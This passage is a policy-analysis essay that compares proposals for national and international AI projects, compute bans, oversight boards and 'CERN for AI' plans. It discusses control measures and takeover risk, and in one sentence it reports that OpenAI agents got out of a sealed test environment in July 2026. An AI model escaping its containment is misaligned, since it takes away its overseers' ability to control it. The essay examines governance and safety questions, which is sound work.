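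A former OpenAI researcher described two software flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model weights and copy them unnoticed. He said managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them. Securing the weights would still leave ideas about training exposed. Researchers told the authors that a single such idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. The authors want much stricter vetting, particularly of people whom Beijing could threaten through relatives or property in China. They concede that the project would lose some of its most capable researchers as a result, since one senior researcher estimated that well over half of those at the leading companies were born abroad.

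These security failures are the first problem to solve for anyone who hopes to use a lead to work on safety. If a rival steals the weights of the newest model, the developer immediately loses its lead in training that model, and the rival can still spend its whole budget on improving it. Harris and Harris conclude that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the companies are secure.

### What they would fix first

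Harris and Harris argue that the United States should secure its existing research before it tries to speed up, because faster progress in a poorly secured laboratory helps China at least as much. They measure security on a scale from a widely cited RAND report. The top level is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers when they treat a target as a top priority. An expert told them that reaching even the level below would take 18 months to two years, which is two to four times the usual estimate of the American lead. The top level would almost certainly require new data centers, because several teams studying whether existing ones can be upgraded had provisionally concluded that they cannot.

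They wrote this in April 2025, when researchers at the leading companies were telling them that AI would automate most software engineering within a year. On that timeline, the project would have to start on a secure site within months to be useful. But chips, power plants and buildings take years, and the government has little reason to pay for protection on that scale before it believes in superintelligence. If the project starts late, it will have to improve security in insecure buildings during the race.

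The project also needs a way to keep control of what it builds. Twelve current or former researchers at the leading companies privately gave Harris and Harris their estimates of the chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Most answers fell between 10% and 80%. The group was small and the range wide, so the estimates show little more than that few of these researchers thought the danger negligible. Harris and Harris are optimistic that researchers can solve the problem well enough for a project of this kind, but they do not want the design to depend on it.

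They therefore propose that several leaders, responsible for strategy, security and control, should all have to approve any training run likely to produce a powerful weapon. A full-time official for AI control would report directly to the head of the project. The leadership should be able to halt development if it found a serious breach, if evidence suggested that control would be too difficult, or if oversight was failing. Private investors would fund better models and share in the profits, while the government would fund security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to pay for. The Department of Energy could supervise the project, but most of the specialists, including some in government, doubted that any agency could run it day to day.

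The plan also goes well beyond safety measures in the usual sense. Harris and Harris want the United States to actively slow China's work, by means that are mostly redacted, and they say every version of the project needs offensive operations from the start. They admit that this could lead to escalation. They also expect China to notice the project's enormous power supply immediately and speed up its own work in response, so the project might shorten the American lead it is meant to lengthen.

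They reply that China is already racing and could hardly try much harder. They cite a trillion-yuan investment plan for AI infrastructure and reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. Those facts show that Beijing values AI highly, but they are weak evidence of a national drive for superintelligence. If Beijing's main aim is adoption, it could still race much harder.

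No national security professional Harris and Harris interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They see one possible basis for cooperation in chips with built-in, tamper-proof monitoring, which would let each side check the other without trusting it. Such chips were still years away, and Harris and Harris want the project to help develop them.

### Designing a project that can stop

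Harris and Harris concentrate on protecting a project from its enemies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) addresses the dangers the project itself would pose to the world. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should start such a project, and assumes that the government has already brought AGI development under its direct control. After interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven features that would make the project less dangerous.

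She sees one clear advantage in a single project. Most frontier developers have published levels of danger at which they promise to stop or add safeguards, but competition gives each a reason to weaken its promise. A government in charge of all the work could set one standard without worrying that the least careful company would gain from it.

Her first group of measures is meant to ensure that bad news reaches the project's leaders. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, and also whenever they had increased the computing effort behind a model by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a prepared list. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a stop. For emergencies, she proposes a system modeled on the one US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president, which in its first year cut the delay from more than nine hours to less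 than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take their case anonymously to independent reviewers.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that training runs should be easy to stop and hard to restart. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run, much as a Toyota assembly line worker can pull a cord to stop production, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. She acknowledges that a saboteur could easily cause delays this way, but accepts the risk because nobody can yet rule out a loss of control within hours.

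A board of civilian experts, with powers set in law by Congress, would decide whether to continue. Before the project trained a large model, used it internally or gave it new permissions, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. The most serious decisions would need more than a simple majority. American nuclear regulation already puts the burden of proof on the developer, requiring reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but no one knows how to calculate such a figure for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a system far more capable than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause.

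She would also separate roles to avoid conflicts of interest. One group would estimate risks and another would manage them, while internal auditors would look for weaknesses in the safety methods. The office that tracks China's progress would be independent of the teams building AGI, since those teams might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious than they should have been.

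Her last concern is AI systems that do AI research. If they made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work, so she wants a fixed limit on the speed-up. A race advocate would do the opposite with automated researchers, and the limit would quickly use up a lead if China didn't set one too.

### When a rival is close

A lead helps safety only if the country holding it is willing to give some of it up. A pause carries little risk of being overtaken while the rival is far behind, but each month of testing adds more risk as the gap closes. The officials who must approve the delay are also the ones the public will blame for losing, so they may use the whole lead to build a more powerful system instead. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Anthropic's safety policy as a precedent, because it allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer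 was overtaking it. A national project would remove that pressure between American companies but not between the United States and China.

Aschenbrenner describes the problem well but does not solve it. In his example, safety measurements on a new system are ambiguous, and the project considers delaying its next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He asks what the project should do but says only that a government chain of command would treat the choice more seriously than a start-up would. His remedy is to make the lead so large that the choice never arises, but he sets no minimum length for the lead and no rule for when the project must start using it.

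Harris and Harris would widen the gap between the United States and China by protecting American research and holding back China's. They grant that if the project came close to superintelligence before it had the tools to control one, pressing on "could create more problems than it solves". In that case they would put off the general system and build narrow ones that give the United States a lasting advantage. They also address the hardest case, a close finish in which nobody is confident of the methods of control, but what they want the United States to have ready for it is redacted in the public version.

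Hastings-Woodhouse does not assume that the lead will be long. She wants Congress and the project to settle the rules before anyone is afraid of losing. Development would stop by default unless there was a convincing safety case, however close China was. The president could order a halt alone, but only the board could allow training to resume. She concedes that fear of losing might still influence the board's judgment without its members noticing. A government that believed China was weeks away could also ask Congress to change the law, or replace the members as their terms ended. Even so, hers is the most convincing of the three answers, because officials would have to overturn a rule openly to continue. Under the other two plans, they would only have to decide not to wait.

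She also plans for what would follow a long pause. The United States would tell China that it had stopped, show it evidence of the danger if possible, and propose a treaty to keep both countries from going further. The treaty would need a reliable way to check what the other country's computers were doing, so she wants a separate team, outside the secret part of the project, to start developing one immediately, perhaps with foreign partners. One group of researchers thinks it could build prototype chips for this purpose in about 18 months, while RAND expects development and deployment to take several years. If the pause came before the chips were ready, neither country could be sure the other had stopped.

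## One international laboratory and a ban on all others

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the United States to propose a treaty only after its own project encounters a danger serious enough to justify stopping. Other safety advocates want the treaty first. Governments would ban everyone from building the most advanced AI, except for one laboratory jointly supported by many countries. The 1946 plan for nuclear material had the same structure.

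### Hogarth's island

Hogarth (2023), in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, brought the idea to a wide audience through the *Financial Times*. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, held a small stake in Anthropic, and later that year became chair of the British government's AI taskforce. He proposed regulating AI according to how much could go wrong, an approach he took from biology. He would regulate narrow AI systems like new drugs, which only have to pass clinical trials and satisfy a regulator. He would treat "God-like AI", his term for a superintelligence that learns and develops on its own, like research that makes viruses more dangerous, which faces strict international rules and has sometimes been halted by laboratory accidents.

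Hogarth called his thought experiment The Island. People trying to build AGI would work in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell a system "off-island" until it was provably safe. He cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research, and said he would support a practical plan to turn the AI companies into a similar organization. He did not explain which countries would run the island or how they would enforce the ban elsewhere.

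### How MAGIC would work

Six months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed members, rules and a means of enforcement for the island. The paper argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system could gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. Governments control biological weapons before anyone engineers one, and the paper calls for the same approach to AI. The consortium would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported.

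"Exclusive" means that nobody else in the world could legally train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that Miotti co-wrote in the same month, uses the same figure and describes it as around the size of ChatGPT.

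Most AI work would stay legal. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, and train general models below the compute limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a second, lower threshold, above which developers would have to report their training runs and accept regular audits by their own government. *Taking control* is stricter about this middle range, requiring developers to show positive evidence of safety. But because the ban is based on compute rather than purpose, it would also apply to narrow systems above the limit.

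Members would enforce the ban by ordering cloud-computing companies, which rent computing power to most AI developers, to block any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new monitoring within a country, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Members would also check one another's enforcement, perhaps by inspecting data centers. Enforcement would be weakest for developers like Google and Meta that own their data centers, because they would be policing themselves.

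In the longer term, members would track advanced AI chips. They could set up a directory and refuse to sell the chips, their designs or the machines that make them to any country that stayed out or broke the rules. This looked manageable in 2023, when the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model.

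The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Its researchers would try to build an equally capable system that they could understand and whose limits they could prove. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

Researchers would work on machines cut off from the internet, in separate groups that knew only their own part of the research. They would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, risk prison if they revealed secrets, and promise not to do similar work elsewhere after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a site in a neutral country like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They admit that a single organization might slow safety research, since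 different groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though that would be harder to guard.

Every country could join, and members would share the benefits. The first benefits would be scientific results from narrow systems similar to AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. These results would be easy to share because another country could use them at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, if at all, and could automate a large part of the economy. Hausenloy and colleagues want the profits from these systems to be distributed fairly but give no formula, whereas CERN's convention at least sets what each member pays.

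They also concede that open membership conflicts with security, so they would let many countries join the ban but only a few carefully selected researchers do the most advanced work. Most members would therefore give up advanced AI development without being able to see what the laboratory was doing.

### Why the ban matters more than the laboratory

MAGIC is designed to be slow, so it would have little influence in a race. Its founders would accept a safety tax, the performance lost by choosing a safer design. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the safer designs they have in mind cannot compete with ordinary models that use more compute. Customers in a market would therefore choose the ordinary models.

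If the laboratory cannot prove its next model safe and stops for a year, a ban on all others means that the most advanced work in the world stops too. Without the ban, companies would carry on, and a year later the laboratory would be studying systems that its competitors had already replaced. It would also struggle to hire. According to the paper, it would attract the best researchers partly because they could do this work nowhere else, which is true only if the law forbids the work outside the laboratory.

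The paper compares MAGIC's exclusivity with that of CERN and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France. The comparison is misleading. CERN and ITER have few rivals because their machines are so expensive, and no law stops another country from building its own. Several companies can already afford to train the most advanced AI models, so only a legal ban could give MAGIC a monopoly.

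A ban without a laboratory would still prevent the dangerous training runs, but members would lose the promised scientific benefits and any planned route to safe AGI. In *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* (2023), Miotti considered the laboratory essential. He wanted to take AGI away from private firms and give it to a trusted global institution, which he hoped the United States and Britain would launch after the AI summit that November. He has since argued only for the ban.

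### From the laboratory to prohibition

In 2024, ControlAI, the non-profit that Miotti founded and runs, published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan that still includes a joint research body but no longer centers on it. Countries would first create laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing because of rogue developers or rivalry between states. In the last phase, researchers would develop the science needed to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

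*A Narrow Path* treats the ban as urgent in itself and places the research later. Its research body, GUARD, would be international, so it could hardly begin before the second phase, when the first controls should already be in force. MAGIC might also grow out of national bans, but that proposal sets no waiting period before the laboratory opens.

In February 2026 Miotti appeared on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)*. In September, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to "pace" AI development, arguing that slower progress toward superintelligence would do nothing about the danger of extinction. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. He rules out a global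 regulator and does not mention a joint laboratory.

The laboratory seems to have disappeared from ControlAI's current program as well. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks countries to adopt domestic rules first and then build pressure for a treaty. Its *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* aims for an international prohibition won by a powerful initial coalition. ControlAI has left open whether anyone should ever try to build superintelligence safely, but it holds that a ban must first be enforced worldwide, so a laboratory like MAGIC could come only after that, if at all.

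The clearest evidence is ControlAI's draft law for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would make developing superintelligence, or recklessly risking it, a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of its model weights. Intending to benefit people or following a safety code would not be a defence, and the ban would also apply to the government. The bill would require the government to seek a treaty imposing the same ban on every signatory. The bill makes no exception for an international laboratory, so MAGIC's staff would be committing a crime if they tried to build superintelligence in Britain.

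The Labour politician Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament on 8 September 2026. He had worked with ControlAI on an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centers in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes that amendment as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence. Miotti reports that more than 70 members of Parliament from several parties publicly asked the prime minister to adopt the new bill. But it is a private member's bill, which an individual politician proposes without the government, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that Parliament very rarely has time to pass such bills.

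US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation on 3 September to permanently ban superintelligence, and again demanded a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Representative Greg Casar joined him in the announcement, and Miotti says their legislation also seeks an international ban. ControlAI has shown congressional offices in both parties a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence without restricting other AI development.

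### A limit that has to keep falling

Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If they improve at Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10²² three years later. A developer who obeyed the original limit in 2026 could therefore build a model that would have required about 30 times that limit in 2023.

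Hausenloy and colleagues anticipated this. They would lower the limit over time, pay for more safety research and have an agency check that developers used the best available safety methods. But each reduction would bring more people under the ban. A limit low enough to stop an efficient model might eventually cover universities and small companies, which would be harder to monitor than 30 organizations. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a compute limit may become unworkable once advanced models are small and cheap.

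Every proposed compute limit is also partly a guess, because nobody has measured the point at which a model becomes dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's figure, and adds a limit on how fast a model may run. It acknowledges that the right number might turn out to be higher or lower as researchers learn how ability grows with compute.

MAGIC's own research could make the problem worse. One way to build a more controllable system is to get the same ability out of a smaller opaque model. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such a method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. They therefore propose reviewing all findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Review would help, but someone could still steal a method, which is much easier than stealing chips.

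The later plans try to restrict the research itself. *A Narrow Path* would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. When readers objected that such a rule would be either too unpopular or too weak, *A Narrow Path* replied that it covers only systems that emerge from mathematical optimization, not software that people write by hand. One reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system emerge that way. ControlAI's British draft makes automated AI research a crime. That might slow algorithmic progress considerably, but human researchers could still find better methods on their own.

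Even supporters of prohibition think there is little time to enact it. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, admits that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe their proposed halt would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new ways of developing AI could weaken it. A compute limit is most useful early, but the political will for one may come only after the technology has made it much less effective.

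### Countries that stay outside

A country that refuses to join could undo the arrangement by continuing to develop advanced AI after the members have stopped their own projects. MAGIC would offer such a country a share of the benefits if it joined and cut off its supply of chips if it didn't. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the United States and China will lead the project together, which would remove the hardest case, a refusal by one of them. They explicitly leave aside whether that is politically feasible.

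Miotti later explained in more detail how a coalition could put pressure on outsiders. Advanced chips depend on TSMC, Nvidia and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce them. Large data centers use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images. If a country started a forbidden project, the coalition could respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

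These measures would probably work against most countries, but China is harder to stop because it has stockpiled and smuggled chips. In September Miotti added that agreements should have "credible deterrence" behind them, but he did not explain what the coalition would do if a nuclear power ignored its sanctions.

Advocates of prohibition hope they will seldom need force. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control, so in principle every government should be able to agree to ban it. Sobel similarly described superintelligence in PoliticsHome as a danger to the country that built it rather than a weapon it could use. The argument is sound if governments believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But Aschenbrenner and the US-China commission's members hope their country can control it, and a government that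 agrees with them would see a ban as giving up a decisive advantage.

MAGIC makes this shared interest harder to rely on. The laboratory exists because its founders hope AGI can eventually be built safely, so a country outside has reason to fear what the members might do with AGI. A ban without a laboratory requires the same sacrifice from every country, but it also removes the benefits that were supposed to persuade smaller countries to join, leaving safety as their only reason.

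### Who decides that a system is safe

Hogarth's proposal and MAGIC both depend on proof of safety, but neither explains what would count as proof. Hausenloy and colleagues do not name a board, a voting rule or a standard of evidence. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they prefer. Their most basic argument that such designs are possible is that humans are human-level systems and have not caused human extinction. This shows at most that human-level intelligence need not cause extinction, and the laboratory could not use it to determine whether a particular machine is safe.

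Without competitors, the laboratory would have less reason to hurry, but its staff would still want their research to succeed, and member governments would be waiting for the profits. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore gives the decision to an outside board. A similar board for MAGIC would have to represent countries that disagree about how much risk to take, and most of them would have no access to the research. Independent scientists also couldn't repeat the laboratory's most important experiments, because doing so would be illegal.

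Some opponents of AGI argue that the laboratory should not be exempt from the limit. If models slightly above the limit are safe, they say, countries will want to train them for their own important projects, and if nobody can be sure the models are safe, an international laboratory should not train them either. This argument goes too far, because a laboratory can take precautions that no company would pay for, and these may make an experiment acceptable there that would be reckless elsewhere. But MAGIC's precautions would have to contain systems more capable than the OpenAI agents that got out of a sealed test environment in July 2026.

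Under a ban, nobody has to prove that a superintelligence is safe, but officials still have to decide what to forbid. ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. Because nobody can safely test for that ability directly, the draft also restricts four skills that might lead to it: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, all without meaningful human direction. The home secretary would set the precautions developers must take and would have to review the reasoning behind them at least every six months.

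Frontier developers are already improving some of these skills. Under ControlAI's draft, deliberately training an AI agent to hack much better on its own would count as helping to develop superintelligence, even if the agent was for the armed forces. The maximum sentence would be life in prison. Miotti insists, however, that his proposal is not about AI in general, which he calls vital for defence.

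## The several institutions called a CERN for AI

Hausenloy and colleagues compared MAGIC with CERN, and many people have used the CERN name for quite different plans. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that works on global governance, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that people have called a "CERN for AI". Some would create a publicly funded counterweight to commercial developers, and others would create an international safety institute that tests models. A third group is meant to secure enough computing power to keep Europe competitive. In the rest, countries would build frontier models together.

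In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the name but admits that it settles very little. It leaves open which countries would take part, who would make the decisions, and whether the project would absorb the companies' work or run alongside it. As early as June 2023, a letter to the *Financial Times* dismissed talk of a CERN for AI as "just rhetoric", according to the press list on *CERN for AI*, a page by CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers. When a politician endorses the idea, it is still unclear whether the laboratory would build frontier models, test them or do science with them, and whether the aim is safety, competitiveness or independence from the United States.

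### Building AGI together

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the name for a joint laboratory in which researchers from many countries would take the final steps to AGI. He said some years ago that the world would eventually need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research, and he returned to the idea at Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in work on larger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He replied "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close.

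His laboratory would build the most powerful AI system in the world, and its purpose would be safety. His support matters because he runs a company that would have to give up its own race to AGI. But the interviewer had asked him to assume that everyone else would agree, which is the hard part, and he did not commit DeepMind to anything without that agreement.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, has worked out how such a laboratory might start. In his plan, a small but growing coalition of companies and countries would first design chips and data centers secure against even the most capable state attackers. This is the top level of the RAND scale that Harris and Harris also use. The members would then pool their safety research. Each company's experts would attack the others' models to find weaknesses, and the members would agree on one set of rules for building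 more powerful systems, including how much risk to accept. They would wait until these steps were done before combining their computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute its benefits around the world, often through weaker versions of the system. Brundage puts security first because thieves would probably steal any advance the coalition made before it could protect its work.

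He expects the partners to distrust one another, so he wants them to commit gradually. One company might give the project 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. The partners could also sign a contract that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. Ideally, the United States would lead from the start, joined early by its closest intelligence partners and by countries that matter to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the coalition would soon have to address the question of China.

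Brundage concedes that a single project of this kind could concentrate power dangerously. He proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading control over it, with public input on how the AI should behave and wide consent for the most serious decisions. But if countries vote, a member with a secret project of its own could vote for delays while it caught up. He suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no such stake.

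When a student at Berkeley asked Brundage why the idea has so little support, he said that it might go against some parties' interests. He later called this answer mediocre and offered another, that nobody had written a detailed plan that dealt with natural doubts about feasibility and fitted the incentives of companies and governments. He says the idea has a low "policy readiness level".

That is only part of the explanation. Brundage's own plan runs to more than 10,000 words, but he leaves open who would sell the technology and calls military use one of the hardest parts. Before agreeing to anything, a company's board would ask about sales and a defense ministry about military use. A longer document could propose answers, but the parties would still want different ones, so his first reply to the student was at least partly right.

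Unlike MAGIC, his plan doesn't depend on a ban. He hopes the coalition will pull so far ahead that a careless outsider could not catch up, and he acknowledges that the strength of outside projects would limit how long the coalition could pause. A national project would face the same limit.

### Research the companies neglect

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, wants a CERN for AI that would not need to beat competitors. He first proposed one in 2017, with medicine in mind, arguing that some problems were too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough to interest companies like Google and Facebook. In October 2023 he applied the same argument to safety. He wrote that every large technology company was making some effort, but together they had achieved little. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, refuse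 harmful requests or foresee the consequences of its own advice.

Marcus would pair the research with an International Agency for AI, which he and the researcher Anka Reuel proposed in April 2023. The agency would be a neutral nonprofit, guided by governments, companies and academics, and would look for both technical solutions and rules. The purpose is safety, but Marcus gives as much attention to the misuse of existing models by criminals and propagandists as to loss of control. The institute could do much of its work without building a frontier model.

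An institute like Marcus's would still need advanced models to study. Brundage points out that outside scientists who want to understand how models work mostly use open ones, which are somewhat behind the best, while research on the best models takes place inside the companies. The institute would therefore depend on the companies for access unless a government required them to provide it. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, has published an essay on whether an institution like CERN could also help countries govern AI, by letting them work together on its problems in a less political setting.

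Other Europeans use the name for an institute that would apply AI to scientific research. The European Union's science advisers proposed one called EDIRAS. An EU official told the news service Science|Business that it would most likely start as a trial within the existing research budget and could expand from 2028. CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics have asked for far more, €100 billion over six years. EDIRAS might help scientists such as chemists a great deal, but it would do little to control AGI or to end Europe's reliance on American models.

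### Europe's own frontier laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objected in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on the use of AI in science and universities. It wanted an institute that could produce world-leading models that people can trust, and it thought these could win Europe a market worth trillions of euros.

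The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the institute would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The average annual cost would be more than twenty times that of building CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, and some from licensing the institute's technology and renting out computing power.

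The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, together with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later at a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology. The institute would take the legal form of a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up to run research programs under Article 187 of one of its two main treaties. EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing program, is also a Joint Undertaking. The founders would not have to negotiate a new treaty like CERN's, but the institute would be part of the EU's institutions.

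Petropoulos and colleagues modeled the research on DARPA, whose program directors have wide freedom to fund outside teams, and added permanent staff for work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. Two independent expert boards would oversee the laboratory. Mission Alignment would check that the research served the laboratory's purpose, and Scaling & Deployment would review the building and release of larger systems. Both would only advise, because the member countries would keep final control through a board of their representatives. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her outside board the power to keep a project stopped, whereas under this plan the governments that had paid for a European product would decide whether to delay it.

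The conflict could be serious because the institute has several purposes. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to improve Europe's economy and security "from day one" and eventually be able to advance the world's most powerful AI responsibly. They expect safety and sales to support each other, since hospitals and manufacturers will buy systems they can rely on. They cite a Deloitte survey in which organizations that trusted AI were about a quarter more likely to adopt it. The survey supports the claim that reliability helps sell AI systems, but a hospital may be equally willing to buy a reliable American one.

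The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case for a wider group of countries. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", middle-sized countries that would pool their resources to preserve their sovereignty and gain more influence over the rules for AI. It cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus is the better fit because European governments backed it to compete with Boeing, whereas CERN has no products to sell.

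### What Europe has paid for

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a CERN for AI in her program for 2024 to 2029. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, she announced €200 billion of AI investment, part of it for a partnership that the Commission compared to CERN. Max Reddel, who co-wrote *Building CERN for AI*, called the partnership's funding "very promising" but asked where the new facilities would be and how they would be run (Research Professional News, *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025).

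Much of the money was not new. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) breaks the €200 billion into €50 billion the Commission assembled from existing programs, probably with contributions from member states, and €150 billion private investors pledged over five years. The investors attached conditions, and some of them might have spent the money in Europe anyway. Warso also notes that the Commission advertised €1 billion for AI adoption in April 2026, but had already set a goal in 2018 of investing at least that much every year. She explains that the Commission works within a seven-year budget and cannot create new money for AI on its own, so it moves funds between programs and announces the total.

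The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition, is the closest thing to a frontier project that the Commission has supported. It invited European developers to propose a model with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, reports that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn was named the winner in June. The consortium will build an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages. The Commission's stated aims are technological sovereignty and the ability to match the best models while keeping to European values.

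The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, according to Key4biz's *AI, la strategia Ue per creare un ecosistema digitale “Made in Europa”* ("AI, the EU strategy to create a digital ecosystem 'Made in Europe'"). That equals about nine days' use of the whole network. A model with many parameters is good only if its developer has enough compute to train it well, and American companies have far more compute.

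The Commission has also backed RAISE, a network that would coordinate AI research across Europe. In *The RAISE Trilemma*, the Centre for Future Generations argues that a network could support frontier laboratories but could not advance general-purpose AI itself, because large training runs need a concentrated team that works together every day. The Centre proposes adding a central hub with its own researchers and computers. It acknowledges that the hub would need much more money, and much sooner, than the EU's next long-term budget is likely to provide.

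European countries have since agreed to set up an actual laboratory, the public-private European Future AI Lab, to work on frontier models and reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It will have just over €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. On 30 November 2026, an EU envoy warned that the continent had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). On that estimate, four to seven months of the time will have passed when the laboratory is due to open.

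The Science|Business viewpoint article *The European Commission is playing with words* objects to the Commission's use of the CERN name on these grounds, and also because computing prizes and research grants create no binding obligation to cooperate. A later Commission could let them lapse, whereas CERN's twelve founders signed a binding treaty that made their cooperation last and let a modest laboratory grow.

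### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Some safety advocates think a CERN for AI would distract from setting and enforcing limits on the technology. They argue that unless the leading companies pause, a new public laboratory would trail them by two or three generations and add another competitor. They think a shortage of research is a smaller problem than governments' lack of the will to set limits and the means to enforce them. They want governments to agree first on "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues nuclear safety standards, supports expert reviews and carries out inspections.

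These critics expect the political agreement to come before the technical details, as it has before. The EU passed its AI Act before anyone had defined all its technical thresholds. Countries signed a general convention on the ozone layer before agreeing on detailed controls in the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened. The critics also see growing support. Hassabis and Altman have both called for a body modeled on the IAEA, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for red lines with enforcement. At a summit in Seoul, companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable.

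This support is weaker than it sounds, because a company gives up little by endorsing an agency that does not exist, and in Seoul each company kept the right to choose its own thresholds. An inspectorate would also need governments to back it. The IAEA's safety standards take effect through national laws, so an AI agency could not make up for a government's unwillingness to act.

Even so, the criticism is convincing against a European laboratory that its founders present as a safety measure. It is weaker against the other plans. Marcus's institute would not compete with the companies, and Hassabis has in mind a situation in which the companies have already paused. Brundage would combine existing developers instead of adding one, though his coalition would also be one more competitor until the largest of them joined.

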